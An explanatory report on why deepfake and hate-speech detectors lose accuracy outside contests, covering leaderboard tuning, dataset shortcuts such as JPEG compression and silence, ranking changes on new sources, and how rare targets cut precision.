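### When tuning matters

Researchers have suggested several reasons why ordinary tuning does less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues add that competing models tend to make many of the same mistakes because they are similar, which leaves less room to pick one that merely suits the test items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, cites a 2019 result that having many classes limits how far test reuse can inflate a score.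 This offers less reassurance for a typical detection contest, which has two classes, than for ImageNet, which has a thousand.

The risk is much greater when a small test set stays in use for a long time, even if its items are secret. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If all entries had a true success rate of 50%, luck alone could put the best score as much as 21 points too high on average, before counting any effect of feedback.

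Even slightly inflated scores can change who wins. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten public submissions in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using the private items. Only two of the other nine differed significantly from the public leader. Tuning or luck could easily have determined the order of the rest, though neither would have much affected how well the winner worked.

Entrants can also tune to the whole source behind the leaderboard, and a private set from the same source can't reveal this. Bönisch and Losaria describe the M5 contest, in which teams forecast sales at the retailer Walmart. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05 because this improved their public scores. The private scores covered the following weeks, when the usual June rise in sales did not appear. Some of the public top 100 fell far down the table, and some teams that had not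 used a multiplier rose by thousands of places. Under the accounting used by Recht and colleagues, most of this loss would count as a change of source, because the multiplier suited the whole public period and not just the particular test items, even though the teams had chosen it by watching the leaderboard.

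## Why do detectors do worse on fakes from new sources?

Detectors can do worse on fakes from new sources because training reinforces any shortcut that separates the fakes in a collection from the genuine items, and that shortcut may be missing or even reversed in material from elsewhere. A detector can become tuned to one source this way without a leaderboard, whereas the teams in the Walmart contest tuned their forecasts to one period of sales by watching one. The resulting drop in performance can be far larger than the drop from leaderboard tuning. In some of the tests below, detectors that had been almost perfect on familiar material did little better than guessing on material from new sources.

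### A shortcut made of compression

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by rounding. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block with 64 numbers, and rounds each number to a multiple of some step size. Lower quality settings use larger steps. With the standard tables, the step for a block's average brightness is 2 at quality 95 and 8 at quality 75. People rarely notice the difference, but a program can detect it easily because the numbers cluster at multiples of the step.

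Suppose a contest organiser saves genuine photographs at quality 95, while the face-swapping program saves its fakes at quality 75. A detector gives an image three points for traces of quality 75 and one point for a mismatched edge around the face, and flags any image with at least two points. The mismatched edge is a real but unreliable sign of a face swap, since it appears in 70% of fakes and 20% of genuine photographs.

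| Material | Points, genuine | Points, fake | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest: genuine at 95, fakes at 75 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Website that saves everything at 75 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Genuine at 75, fakes at 95 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

More test images from the contest would not expose the problem, because the same software would have saved them. On the website, raising the threshold to four points would give a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, which is all the edge cue could provide. No threshold helps in the last row, because the shortcut now favors the wrong class. An AUC well below 0.5 on new material often indicates a reversed shortcut.

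The detector would learn to rely heavily on the compression cue, because that cue is enough to classify every training image correctly. It would then make few errors from which it could learn about edges.

The quality settings in this example come from the 2025 DeepID challenge on forged identity documents. In *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues report that the winning team, Sunlight, found that the genuine images had quality 95 and the fakes 75. The team recompressed its training images at random qualities between 70 and 100, which makes the original difference a much weaker cue.

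Downloadable detectors appear to use similar cues. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested six of them. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company that benefits if free detectors look weak, but they published their code and data for others to check. Despite the title, they made their own fakes, more than 500,000 of them, rather than using ones found in circulation. They did this by applying two face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, to three public collections of face photographs.

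In one experiment, Pirogov and Artemev compressed the fakes to quality 75 and left the genuine photographs alone. This raised the AUC of a detector called MAT on SimSwap fakes from 0.80 to 0.88. Compression tends to destroy evidence of faking, so MAT was probably treating compression itself as a sign of a fake, and Pirogov and Artemev interpret the result the same way. Shrinking the fakes to at most 128 pixels lowered MAT's AUC from 0.99 to 0.35 on one collection of photographs and raised it from 0.49 to 0.90 on another.

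Before any compression or shrinking, MAT was almost perfect at detecting face swaps in a collection of everyday faces but no better than chance on high-resolution celebrity portraits. The same program made both sets of fakes, so the difference came from the photographs alone.

Another detector, SBI, was much steadier, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 for SimSwap fakes on all three collections. Its developers trained it without any deepfakes. They made each training fake by blending a genuine photograph with an altered copy of itself, so both classes came from the same cameras and showed the same people. This removes many shortcuts, but SBI's AUC was still only 0.70 to 0.79 for Inswapper fakes, and shrinking the SimSwap fakes reduced its AUC for those from 0.96 to 0.39 overall.

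### When the genuine recordings are the problem

ASVspoof is a series of contests in detecting fake speech. In the deepfake task of its 2021 edition, a change of source had effects that at first looked like those of leaderboard tuning. Entrants trained their detectors on recordings from the 2019 edition. For six weeks, they could submit up to three times a day and see their scores on a "progress" set. They then had four days to make a single submission on the remaining data, the evaluation set.

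*ASVspoof 2021*, the organisers' first report (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), shows that the best equal error rate (EER) on the progress set fell from 11.6% to 0.10% over six weeks, but the best on the evaluation set was 15.64%. The report calls the gap "an indication of overfitting to the progress partition", while noting that the evaluation set also contained unfamiliar attacks and compression methods.

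It also contained speech from two sources that the organisers had not disclosed, the Voice Conversion Challenges (VCC) of 2018 and 2020. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a longer analysis, recalculated the EERs for different combinations of genuine and fake speech. The table shows results for the winning team, T23, and the organisers' strongest baseline detector.

| Genuine speech from | Fakes from | EER, T23 | EER, baseline |
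|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 22.38% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% | 6.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | VCC 2018 and 2020 | 0.60% | 3.09% |
| VCC 2018 | All sources | 23.39% | 34.44% |
| VCC 2020 | All sources | 16.98% | 31.48% |

T23's EER was only 0.33% on the other items from the 2019 source. It should have done badly on those too if it had merely tuned its detector to the progress items. Even if T23 held the 0.10% record on the progress set, which neither report states, tuning would explain only about a quarter of a percentage point of the gap. "Overfitting" is accurate only in Liu and colleagues' looser sense, that the detectors had become too closely fitted to the 2019 recordings.

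The detectors did worse because the genuine speech was unfamiliar. When the genuine speech came from 2019, adding fakes from the VCC collections barely affected T23. When it came from VCC, the EER rose to between 17% and 23%, because the detectors gave genuine VCC recordings scores closer to those of fakes. Users would get false alarms about real people or, if they raised the threshold to avoid them, would miss fakes.

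T23 may have achieved the 0.60% in the third row without being able to recognise new kinds of fakes. It may have caught the VCC fakes because it gave low scores to anything that didn't resemble the 2019 recordings, which would also explain its low scores for genuine VCC speech.

Silence could be part of that resemblance. Liu and colleagues scored each uncompressed clip only by the share of it that contained no speech. This measure had an EER of 25% within the 2019 material and 9% when the genuine speech came from 2019 and the fakes from VCC. The lower error was at least partly due to differences between the two sources, since the measure also separated genuine 2019 speech from genuine VCC 2018 speech with an EER of 12%.

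The organisers had also included a hidden set of clips from the 2019 source with the silences removed. The ten best detectors did substantially worse on these, especially when the fakes came from text-to-speech programs. The original recordings have long silences at the start or end, which those programs do not reproduce. A detector could therefore use the length of the silence as a cue, although that length depends on how someone edited the collection and is weak evidence of whether a voice is real.

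Changes in transmission did far less harm. For another task in the same contest, the organisers sent speech from the 2019 speakers over internet and ordinary telephone connections. The training data contained no such calls, yet the winner had an EER of 1.32%. Entrants knew that the test would involve telephone lines, and the winning team had imitated their effects in its training data. Entrants did not know that the test would include VCC recordings, so they could not imitate those.

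Broader training material seems to help with unannounced sources too. Liu and colleagues list later detectors, built on speech models pretrained with outside data, that reached an EER of 2.85% on the deepfake evaluation set. The contest rules had forbidden such models. The organisers also disclosed the extra sources after the contest, which gave the later researchers an advantage.

### What a general-purpose model can already separate

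If the fakes in a benchmark differ from its genuine items in obvious ways, a program with no special knowledge of faking should do well on it. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this principle to audit image, video and speech benchmarks in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* They took models that had learned general features of each medium from large collections but had not been taught to detect fakes. They left the models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which weights the features and adds them up.

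For the video benchmark, the classifier was trained on genuine videos and fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. Its average AUC across the benchmark's generators was 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and it beat eight of the ten leading specialised detectors. On the image benchmark, it scored 0.797, compared with 0.830 for the best detector. On the ASVspoof 2019 speech data, its EER was 4.78%, compared with 4.04% for the best single system in that contest.

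These results slightly overstate performance because each general-purpose model has many layers, and the reported figures are for the layer that did best on the test data. On the image benchmark, for instance, the same type of classifier scored 0.797 using layer 6 and 0.483 using layer 11.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of images, video or speech, and that high scores are weak evidence of forensic skill. The conclusion about scores is well supported, but the one about general understanding needs more caution, because a general-purpose model could also pick up real traces of synthesis. The audit doesn't identify which features the classifiers used, so it can't show that those features were shortcuts.

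It does help explain why some generators are harder to detect than others. For each generator, Pagon and colleagues measured how far its output lay from the genuine training items and from the nearest group of training fakes, using the general-purpose features. They then took the difference:

Δ = distance to genuine items − distance to nearest training fakes

Generators with a higher Δ, whose output was relatively closer to the training fakes, tended to be easier to detect. The correlation varied by layer and reached about 0.74 for video, 0.63 for images and 0.70 for speech. The video classifier's AUC was 1.00 on Open-Sora itself and 0.63 on another generator, Wan. If many of the generators in a thirty-generator benchmark resemble the one a detector trained on, the benchmark may provide far fewer than thirty separate tests of whether the detector can handle new fakes.

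### Fakes that people had already met

Researchers can also collect material that people come across online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on files that users submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free deepfake-checking service, and on posts that X users flagged as possibly manipulated. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the files by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out files they could not classify.

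Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three open-source detectors, calculated from the published AUCs.

| Medium | AUC on original test data | AUC on the 2024 collection | Best AUC after retraining | AUC of the top commercial model |
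|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, not percentage points, and the published AUCs imply a fall of only 41% for video. Even so, these percentages understate the loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a 50% fall would reduce even a perfect detector to guessing. The video detectors kept about a tenth of their original advantage over guessing, and the audio detectors kept almost none.

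The gains from retraining suggest that much of the failure came from the original training data. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Retraining on a collection that included such clips reduced the difference to 5.4%. But the retrained detectors were tested on files from the same collection, so their scores may not hold on another new source.

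No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues consider a lower limit for human analysts, based on how often their labellers agreed. The commercial audio result is probably too favourable, because when the labellers could not trace a clip's source, they marked it as fake only if they heard signs of faking and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

The collection is also harder than ordinary uploads, because people submitted files they were already unsure about. Its generators, languages and editing styles differ from the older datasets', so the drops in performance reflect both a change of source and several years of progress in making fakes.

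Academic detectors also did poorly on political deepfakes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents on social media. The best academic detectors had an AUC of 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos.

The published percentages imply that the academic detectors processed 188 images, only 15 of them genuine, so the best AUC on images could easily be ten points too high or too low. Accuracy is even less informative. F3Net had the highest image accuracy of the academic detectors, at 89%, but a program that flagged every image as fake would have scored 92%. The same arithmetic shows that F3Net flagged all 15 genuine images as fake.

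Some commercial tools did far better. Four had an AUC of at least 0.94 on the images, although the best on videos had only 0.78. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that being able to search online may have helped the paid models. If so, they would identify a political fake more easily if fact-checkers had already exposed it than if it had been posted an hour ago.

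New material can also expose a badly set threshold. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial tools, general-purpose models and open-source detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fake. The paper describes this as a stress test, and its 21 genuine images are too few to give precise false positive rates.

Hive's commercial detector had an AUC of 0.90 on these images but caught only 30% of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5. It raised no false alarms, so it would probably have caught many more at a lower threshold. In the test by Lin and colleagues ten months earlier, Hive's tool caught 82% of the fake political images, with an AUC of 0.94. The product may have changed in between, but a buyer who saw only the two AUCs would not expect such different detection rates.

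Neural Defend, another commercial tool, did well even on difficult new material, with an AUC of 0.98 and a recall of 99%, although it wrongly flagged about one genuine image in seven.

### Do rankings survive a change of source?

Detectors can change rank on new material, which may be a bigger problem for a buyer than lower scores, because the best detector in a contest may not be the best afterwards. In Facebook's 2020 contest, the top five finished in nearly the opposite order on the internet clips. Evidence from later contests is mixed on whether rankings hold.

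The RADAR Challenge 2026, on fake speech, had a development phase in English, followed by an evaluation phase with 102,726 clips in several languages, more recent speech generators and heavier sound processing. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, report these results for the four teams that led the final ranking:

| Team | Development EER | Development rank | Evaluation EER | Evaluation rank |
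|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.63% | 3 | 5.10% | 1 |
| A | 1.27% | 1 | 5.67% | 2 |
| J | 16.03% | 10 | 8.04% | 3 |
| B | 4.46% | 2 | 9.05% | 4 |

The three teams that led in the development phase all stayed in the top four, so their earlier scores were informative. But team A's lead of more than three points disappeared, and team J overtook team B even though J's error rate had been more than three times B's.

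Team J's rise probably reflects its later work as much as its original detector. The organisers released the development labels between the phases, which teams could use to find and correct mistakes. The evaluation data seem to have been harder, since the organisers' unchanged baseline worsened from 37.7% to 42.6%, yet team J halved its error. Luong and colleagues have not yet published results by language or generator, so the cause of each team's change is unknown.

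DeepID gives a cleaner comparison because its organisers tested the same submitted programs on material from both the training source and a new one. Entrants trained their programs on FantasyID, a set of invented identity cards. The test sets were more FantasyID cards and a private set of 20,000 images of real identity documents, some of which the organisers had altered. They scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. F1 depends on the share of fakes in the test set, so scores in the table are best compared within a column.

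| Entry | F1, FantasyID | F1, real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |

UAM-Biometrics ranked last of these seven on the invented cards and first on the real documents. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without UAM-Biometrics it would be 0.66, so that one entry accounts for most of the disagreement. Selection also contributes, as it did among Facebook's top five, because Korshunov and colleagues list only entries that beat the baseline on a combined score.

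Sunlight won because the combined score weighted the invented cards at 0.3 and the real documents at 0.7. A bank that wanted to check real documents would have done better with UAM-Biometrics. That team adapted an existing forgery detector, TruFor, with a training method that discouraged large changes to its original features. This may have preserved more general signs of forgery, but other entries also built on TruFor without the same success. The fixed threshold may have hurt UAM-Biometrics on the invented cards, where Korshunov and colleagues found that every method except Sunlight's needed a different threshold to perform well.

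Rankings changed less in the ASVspoof deepfake task, even though the scores got much worse. Among the top five teams and the baseline, T23 and T20 had the two lowest EERs on the 2019 material and on both sets of genuine VCC speech. The rank correlation with the 2019 results was 0.83 for VCC 2018 and 0.71 for VCC 2020.

This is closer to the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found with photographs. But they drew their new test sets from the original sources, whereas contest organisers may deliberately choose a very different second source. The photograph classifiers also ranged from mediocre to excellent, while contest leaders often have similar scores.

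Shortcuts can also reverse the ranking of detectors whose contest scores are far apart. Suppose a rival to the invented JPEG detector ignores compression and has a better edge test, which finds a mismatched edge in 80% of fakes and 10% of genuine photographs. Its AUC is 0.85 whatever the compression. The first detector beats it in the contest with an AUC of 1.00, but falls to 0.75 on the website that saves everything at quality 75, where the rival still scores 0.85. A larger test set from the contest's own source would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

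## What happens to a score when the target is rare?

A detector can have the same recall and false positive rate on new material as it did in a contest and still be much less useful, because its precision falls when targets are rarer. Organisers usually put plenty of targets in a test set, since seven fakes in a thousand clips would be too few to measure recall well. Hateful posts on a social network may be rarer than seven in a thousand.

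### From a balanced test to ordinary traffic

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N items, πN are targets, and the detector correctly flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are innocent, and it wrongly flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

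| Share of posts that are hateful | Correct flags per 100,000 posts | False flags per 100,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 0.7% | 665 | 4,965 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

As the base rate falls below 10%, the number of correct flags falls toward zero, but the number of false flags barely changes because nearly all the posts are already innocent. The same arithmetic applies to malware tests with unrealistic class ratios, and to a teacher checking essays from a mostly honest class.

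In terms of odds, the formula becomes

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

The detector affects precision only through r/f, the ratio of recall to false positive rate, which is 19 here. At a base rate of 0.7%, that ratio would have to be 142 for half the flags to be correct and about 1,280 for 90% of them to be correct. With recall still at 95%, 90% precision would require a false positive rate of 0.07%.

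A typical contest is too small to confirm a rate that low. On 2,000 innocent items, such a detector would make one or two false alarms on average. Even if it made none, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, which would reduce precision to 82%.

### Weighted precision

The organisers of Facebook's deepfake contest proposed a way to estimate precision in ordinary traffic from a test set with far too many fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues suppose that there are x genuine videos for each fake in traffic and y for each fake in the test set. They define α = x/y and count every false alarm α times:

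weighted precision = TP / (TP + α · FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FP is the number of genuine clips it flags. If half the test set is fake, y is 1 and this is equivalent to the formula above. A base rate of 0.7% corresponds to an α of 142.

Dolhansky and colleagues plot the contest entries with α = 100, which corresponds to about one fake in a hundred videos. This is generous to the entries, since they also write that fakes may be rarer than one in a million. On the internet half of the private test set, the winning model had 98% precision at its strictest published threshold, but its weighted precision with α = 100 was only 33%. At the threshold that caught 90% of the fakes, its weighted precision was about 1%. With α at one million, even the strictest threshold would produce around 20,000 false alarms for each fake caught.

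The organisers found the metric too noisy for ranking because it can depend on very few false alarms. The 33% is based on five, and a count of five is compatible with a true average of about two to twelve, so the weighted precision could be anywhere from about 18% to 60%. The formula also assumes that the genuine clips in the test resemble genuine clips in traffic, but Facebook deliberately included difficult ones.

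### What AUC and EER leave out

AUC and EER, like recall and the false positive rate, do not depend on the base rate. This makes them convenient for comparing detectors across datasets, but they do not reflect how performance worsens when targets become rare, and they can even rank the wrong detector higher.

Two hypothetical detectors of hateful posts, A and B, both have an AUC of 0.99. A's scores for hateful and innocent posts follow two bell curves of equal width, and its EER is 5%. B gives its highest scores to the 1% of innocent posts that quote a slur to condemn it, and ranks every other innocent post below every hateful one. Its EER is only 1%, so a contest would rank B level with A on AUC and ahead of it on EER.

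Now suppose that 0.7% of posts are hateful. With a strict threshold that flags 0.1% of innocent posts, A still catches 58% of the hateful ones. That is about 405 correct flags and 99 false ones per 100,000 posts, a precision of 80%. B's precision can never exceed 41%, because any threshold low enough to catch a hateful post also flags all 993 quotations, and there are only 700 hateful posts. When targets are rare, precision depends on the very top of the ranking, and AUC gives that region little weight.

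Average precision does change with the base rate, so it reveals the problem. But its values can't be compared directly between collections with different shares of targets, which makes the best available evidence on hate speech harder to interpret.

### A random day of tweets

Researchers build most hate-speech datasets by searching for offensive keywords, because a random sample would contain very little hate. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a random sample instead. They started from every tweet posted during the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and dropped the retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, where "offensive" covers insults and profanity that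 do not attack a group.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The detectors, all publicly available in August 2024, were models built for hate speech, two small general-purpose language models, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service. Their average precision, averaged over detectors, languages and countries, was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses.

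The best detector for each language or country scored a mean of about 20%, higher than the overall average. The language models were at a disadvantage because each tweet's score was the share of three runs in which the model answered "hateful". That score could take only four values, so it could not rank the most suspicious tweets against each other.

Tonneau and colleagues examined the best detectors' errors. Among the 50 highest-scored tweets, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful, and in some samples these outnumbered the hateful ones. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones overall, so a detector that confuses the two produces many false positives. Many high-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate speech without endorsing it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

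In 10 of the 12 samples, the hateful tweets that the detectors missed were disproportionately attacks on political groups, and in 7 they were disproportionately attacks based on gender. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate. Detectors performed better where the targets in the academic datasets matched those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but the number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. These findings are only suggestive, because there are just 12 samples and some contain few hateful tweets (Kenya's has 31).

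No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country, so Tonneau and colleagues advise against automatic removal with these detectors. They also considered human review, and found that moderators who checked the 1% of tweets that a detector scored highest would find 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. Checking the top 10% would find 70–90% in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. For English, 10% of a day's tweets is 5.1 million. At an average base rate of 0.7%, with 80% of the hateful tweets found, about one in 18 of the reviewed tweets would be hateful.

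### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

The fall from 40% to 9.4% does not by itself show a loss of skill, because the average precision of a random ranking is about the base rate. On these tweets, 9.4% is roughly thirteen times what guessing would achieve. Guessing would score far higher on the academic datasets. The paper on NaijaHate, a related Nigerian dataset, puts the hateful share of English hate-speech datasets at 31%.

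The review figures are a better test, and they show that these detectors are imperfect but far better than guessing. Nearly all tweets are innocent, so the share that moderators review is almost the same as the false positive rate. A typical detector therefore has a recall of 70–90% at a false positive rate of just under 10%. Joining that point to the ends of the ROC curve (recall against false positive rate) with straight lines gives an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, and the real curve probably lies above those lines.

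If we discarded non-hateful tweets at random until 31% of those left were hateful, recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, so we can recalculate precision. Even at the lower ends of the ranges above, at 20% and 70% recall, average precision would be at least 66%, assuming that precision falls as recall rises. Perspective scored lower on the English academic datasets, at either 53% or 59% (the paper prints both). If English tweets are typical, the base rate can account for the entire drop, and the detectors may have separated hate from everything else better on random tweets than on the academic datasets.

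The 31% is the least reliable number in this calculation. One English detector scored only 22% on the pooled academic data, so the hateful share there may be smaller. If the share were 20%, the recalculated figure would be at least 55%, about the same as Perspective's actual score. With either share, there is no sign of a large overall loss in the ability to tell hateful text from other text in English.

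This makes sense because researchers collect academic datasets by keyword search, which returns innocent posts full of slurs and insults that are hard to tell from hate. A random sample contains mostly posts about football, greetings and advertisements, which are easy to classify. Moving to ordinary traffic therefore makes hateful posts rarer and innocent posts easier to recognize, and average precision combines both effects in one number.

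Researchers could separate them by weighting both collections to the same proportions of hateful, offensive and neutral posts, then computing precision at the same recall. Any remaining difference would be a change in how well the model distinguishes hateful posts from others. They could also compare recall at a fixed false positive rate, separately for offensive and neutral posts. The HateDay tweets are public, so this would need no new labelling.

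#### The Nigerian test

*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such a comparison. The team collected 2.2 billion tweets from users in Nigeria and trained detectors on about 4,000 of them, chosen so that more than a quarter were hateful. They tested on three sets: tweets held out from the training collection, about 2,000 tweets that their models had scored highly, and a random sample of 30,000. Half of the high-scored tweets were hateful, compared with 0.16% (49 tweets) of the random sample.

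The table gives average precision for five detectors. XLM-T, a language model, appears twice because the researchers trained one version on Nigerian tweets and another on HateXplain, an American dataset. The second version's held-out score comes from HateXplain posts.

| Detector | Training data for the task | Held-out | High-scored (50% hateful) | Random (0.16% hateful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
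| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 79.0% | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| XLM-T | HateXplain | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | Undisclosed | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |

Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the rarity of hate may explain why scores fall on random tweets, and for their own best detectors it probably explains the whole fall. Reviewing the top-ranked 1% of random tweets would find 60% of the hate, and reviewing 10% would find 76%. If 28% of the tweets were hateful, as in the training collection, such a detector would have an average precision between 77% and 93%. NaijaXLM-T's held-out score of 83.4% is inside that range. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty from the small number of hateful tweets.

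Rarity can't explain why the American version of XLM-T did no better than guessing on the high-scored Nigerian tweets, since half of them were hateful. The model had the highest held-out score in the table. On the Nigerian tweets, however, it mistakenly gave very high scores to a Hausa greeting, for example, because the greeting contains a word used as an antisemitic slur in the United States. This is the change-of-source problem again, and on random tweets the low base rate makes it look even worse.

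The order of the detectors stayed fairly stable across the three sets, according to Tonneau and colleagues, but the gaps between them changed. When trained on the same data, NaijaXLM-T led XLM-T by about four points on the held-out tweets, but its average precision on random tweets was about 50% higher. Contest entries that seem nearly tied may therefore differ considerably in how many false alarms they would cause.

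### Two moderation contests

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, ran a Kaggle contest on detecting toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The contest had about 160,000 training comments and 153,000 test comments, used six labels such as "threat" and "insult", and scored entries by AUC, according to *Towards Integration of Statistical Hypothesis Tests into Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Most of the comments were harmless. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 labels per comment, so at most a fifth of the comments had any label.

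A model can have a high AUC on these comments but fairly modest precision. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) reports that a public model, trained on data from Jigsaw's contests, had an AUC of 0.98 on the Wikipedia test set but an F1 of 0.76. If its precision and recall were both 0.76 and a tenth of the comments were toxic, its false positive rate would be 2.7%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would fall from 0.76 to 0.17 on a site where 0.7% of comments were toxic.

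A later Jigsaw contest supplied English training comments and tested entrants on several languages. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Perspective's developers report that their single model had an AUC of 0.9367, slightly below the winner's. They describe the leading entries' methods, such as combining many models, as highly infeasible in practice. Perspective was later the best detector in most of the HateDay samples, which Tonneau and colleagues attribute to its developers' focus on performance in use. But its average precision on English tweets was only 10%.

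In Facebook's 2020 Hateful Memes Challenge, entrants built programs to judge an image and its caption together, since each may be harmless alone. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) reports more than 3,300 participants and a top AUC of 0.8450 on a new test set. The top five entries were 70–75% accurate, according to *Hateful Memes*, a summary by the contest's host, DrivenData. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), the paper that introduced the data, reports that people were 84.7% accurate on an earlier test set.

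*Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) claims a higher AUC, 0.923, as the winning score, for a model with added rules taken from the training set. Zhong is not among Facebook's five official winners, but *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) calls this the winning entry and says it exploited a statistical bias in how Facebook had generated the memes.

Kirk and colleagues tested the contest's baseline models, though not the winners, on memes from Pinterest. They kept the hateful share at 37% in both samples, so the base rate can't explain any difference in scores. The F1 of the best baseline that combined image and text fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Part of the drop came from having to extract the Pinterest captions from the images, whereas Facebook had supplied the contest captions as clean text. The F1 of a simple classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on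 about 400 million captioned images from the internet, went from 0.56 to 0.57.

These scores are low. Flagging every meme would give an F1 of 0.54 at this base rate, and only the CLIP models matched or beat that on Pinterest. The labels are also rough, because Kirk and colleagues treated a meme as hateful if it came up in a search for terms such as "offensive memes".

The loss was clearer on memes from 4chan, a largely unmoderated message board. In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) trained a model called UNITER on the contest data with the second-placed entrant's settings. Its AUC was 0.56 on 1,751 4chan memes, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the top five entries in the contest. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so this is a real loss of discrimination, or at least a disagreement about what counts as hateful.

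To imitate deployment, Jennifer and colleagues made 57% of their test memes harmless, but the share in ordinary traffic is far higher. UNITER caught 24% of the hateful memes with a precision of 54%, which implies a false positive rate of about 15%. If 0.7% of memes were hateful, its precision would be 1.1%, hardly better than picking memes at random.

### Language models as moderators

Larger models make fewer errors, but the same formula applies. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tested a language model on 934 risky and 566 benign items. When the model could consult relevant stored experience, its recall was 98.8% and its false positive rate was 7.1%. Those rates give a precision of 96% on the test, but would give 9% if only 0.7% of items were risky.

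With randomly chosen experience instead, recall fell to 90.9% and the false positive rate to 4.4%. Of the four settings, this one had the worst balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of benign items passed, and consulting relevant experience had the best. Yet random experience gives higher precision, by 97% to 96% on the test and by 13% to 9% at a base rate of 0.7%. An operator might still prefer relevant experience because it misses far fewer risky items. But balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a percentage point of false alarms and a percentage point of misses, although in ordinary traffic a point of false alarms involves about 140 times as many posts.

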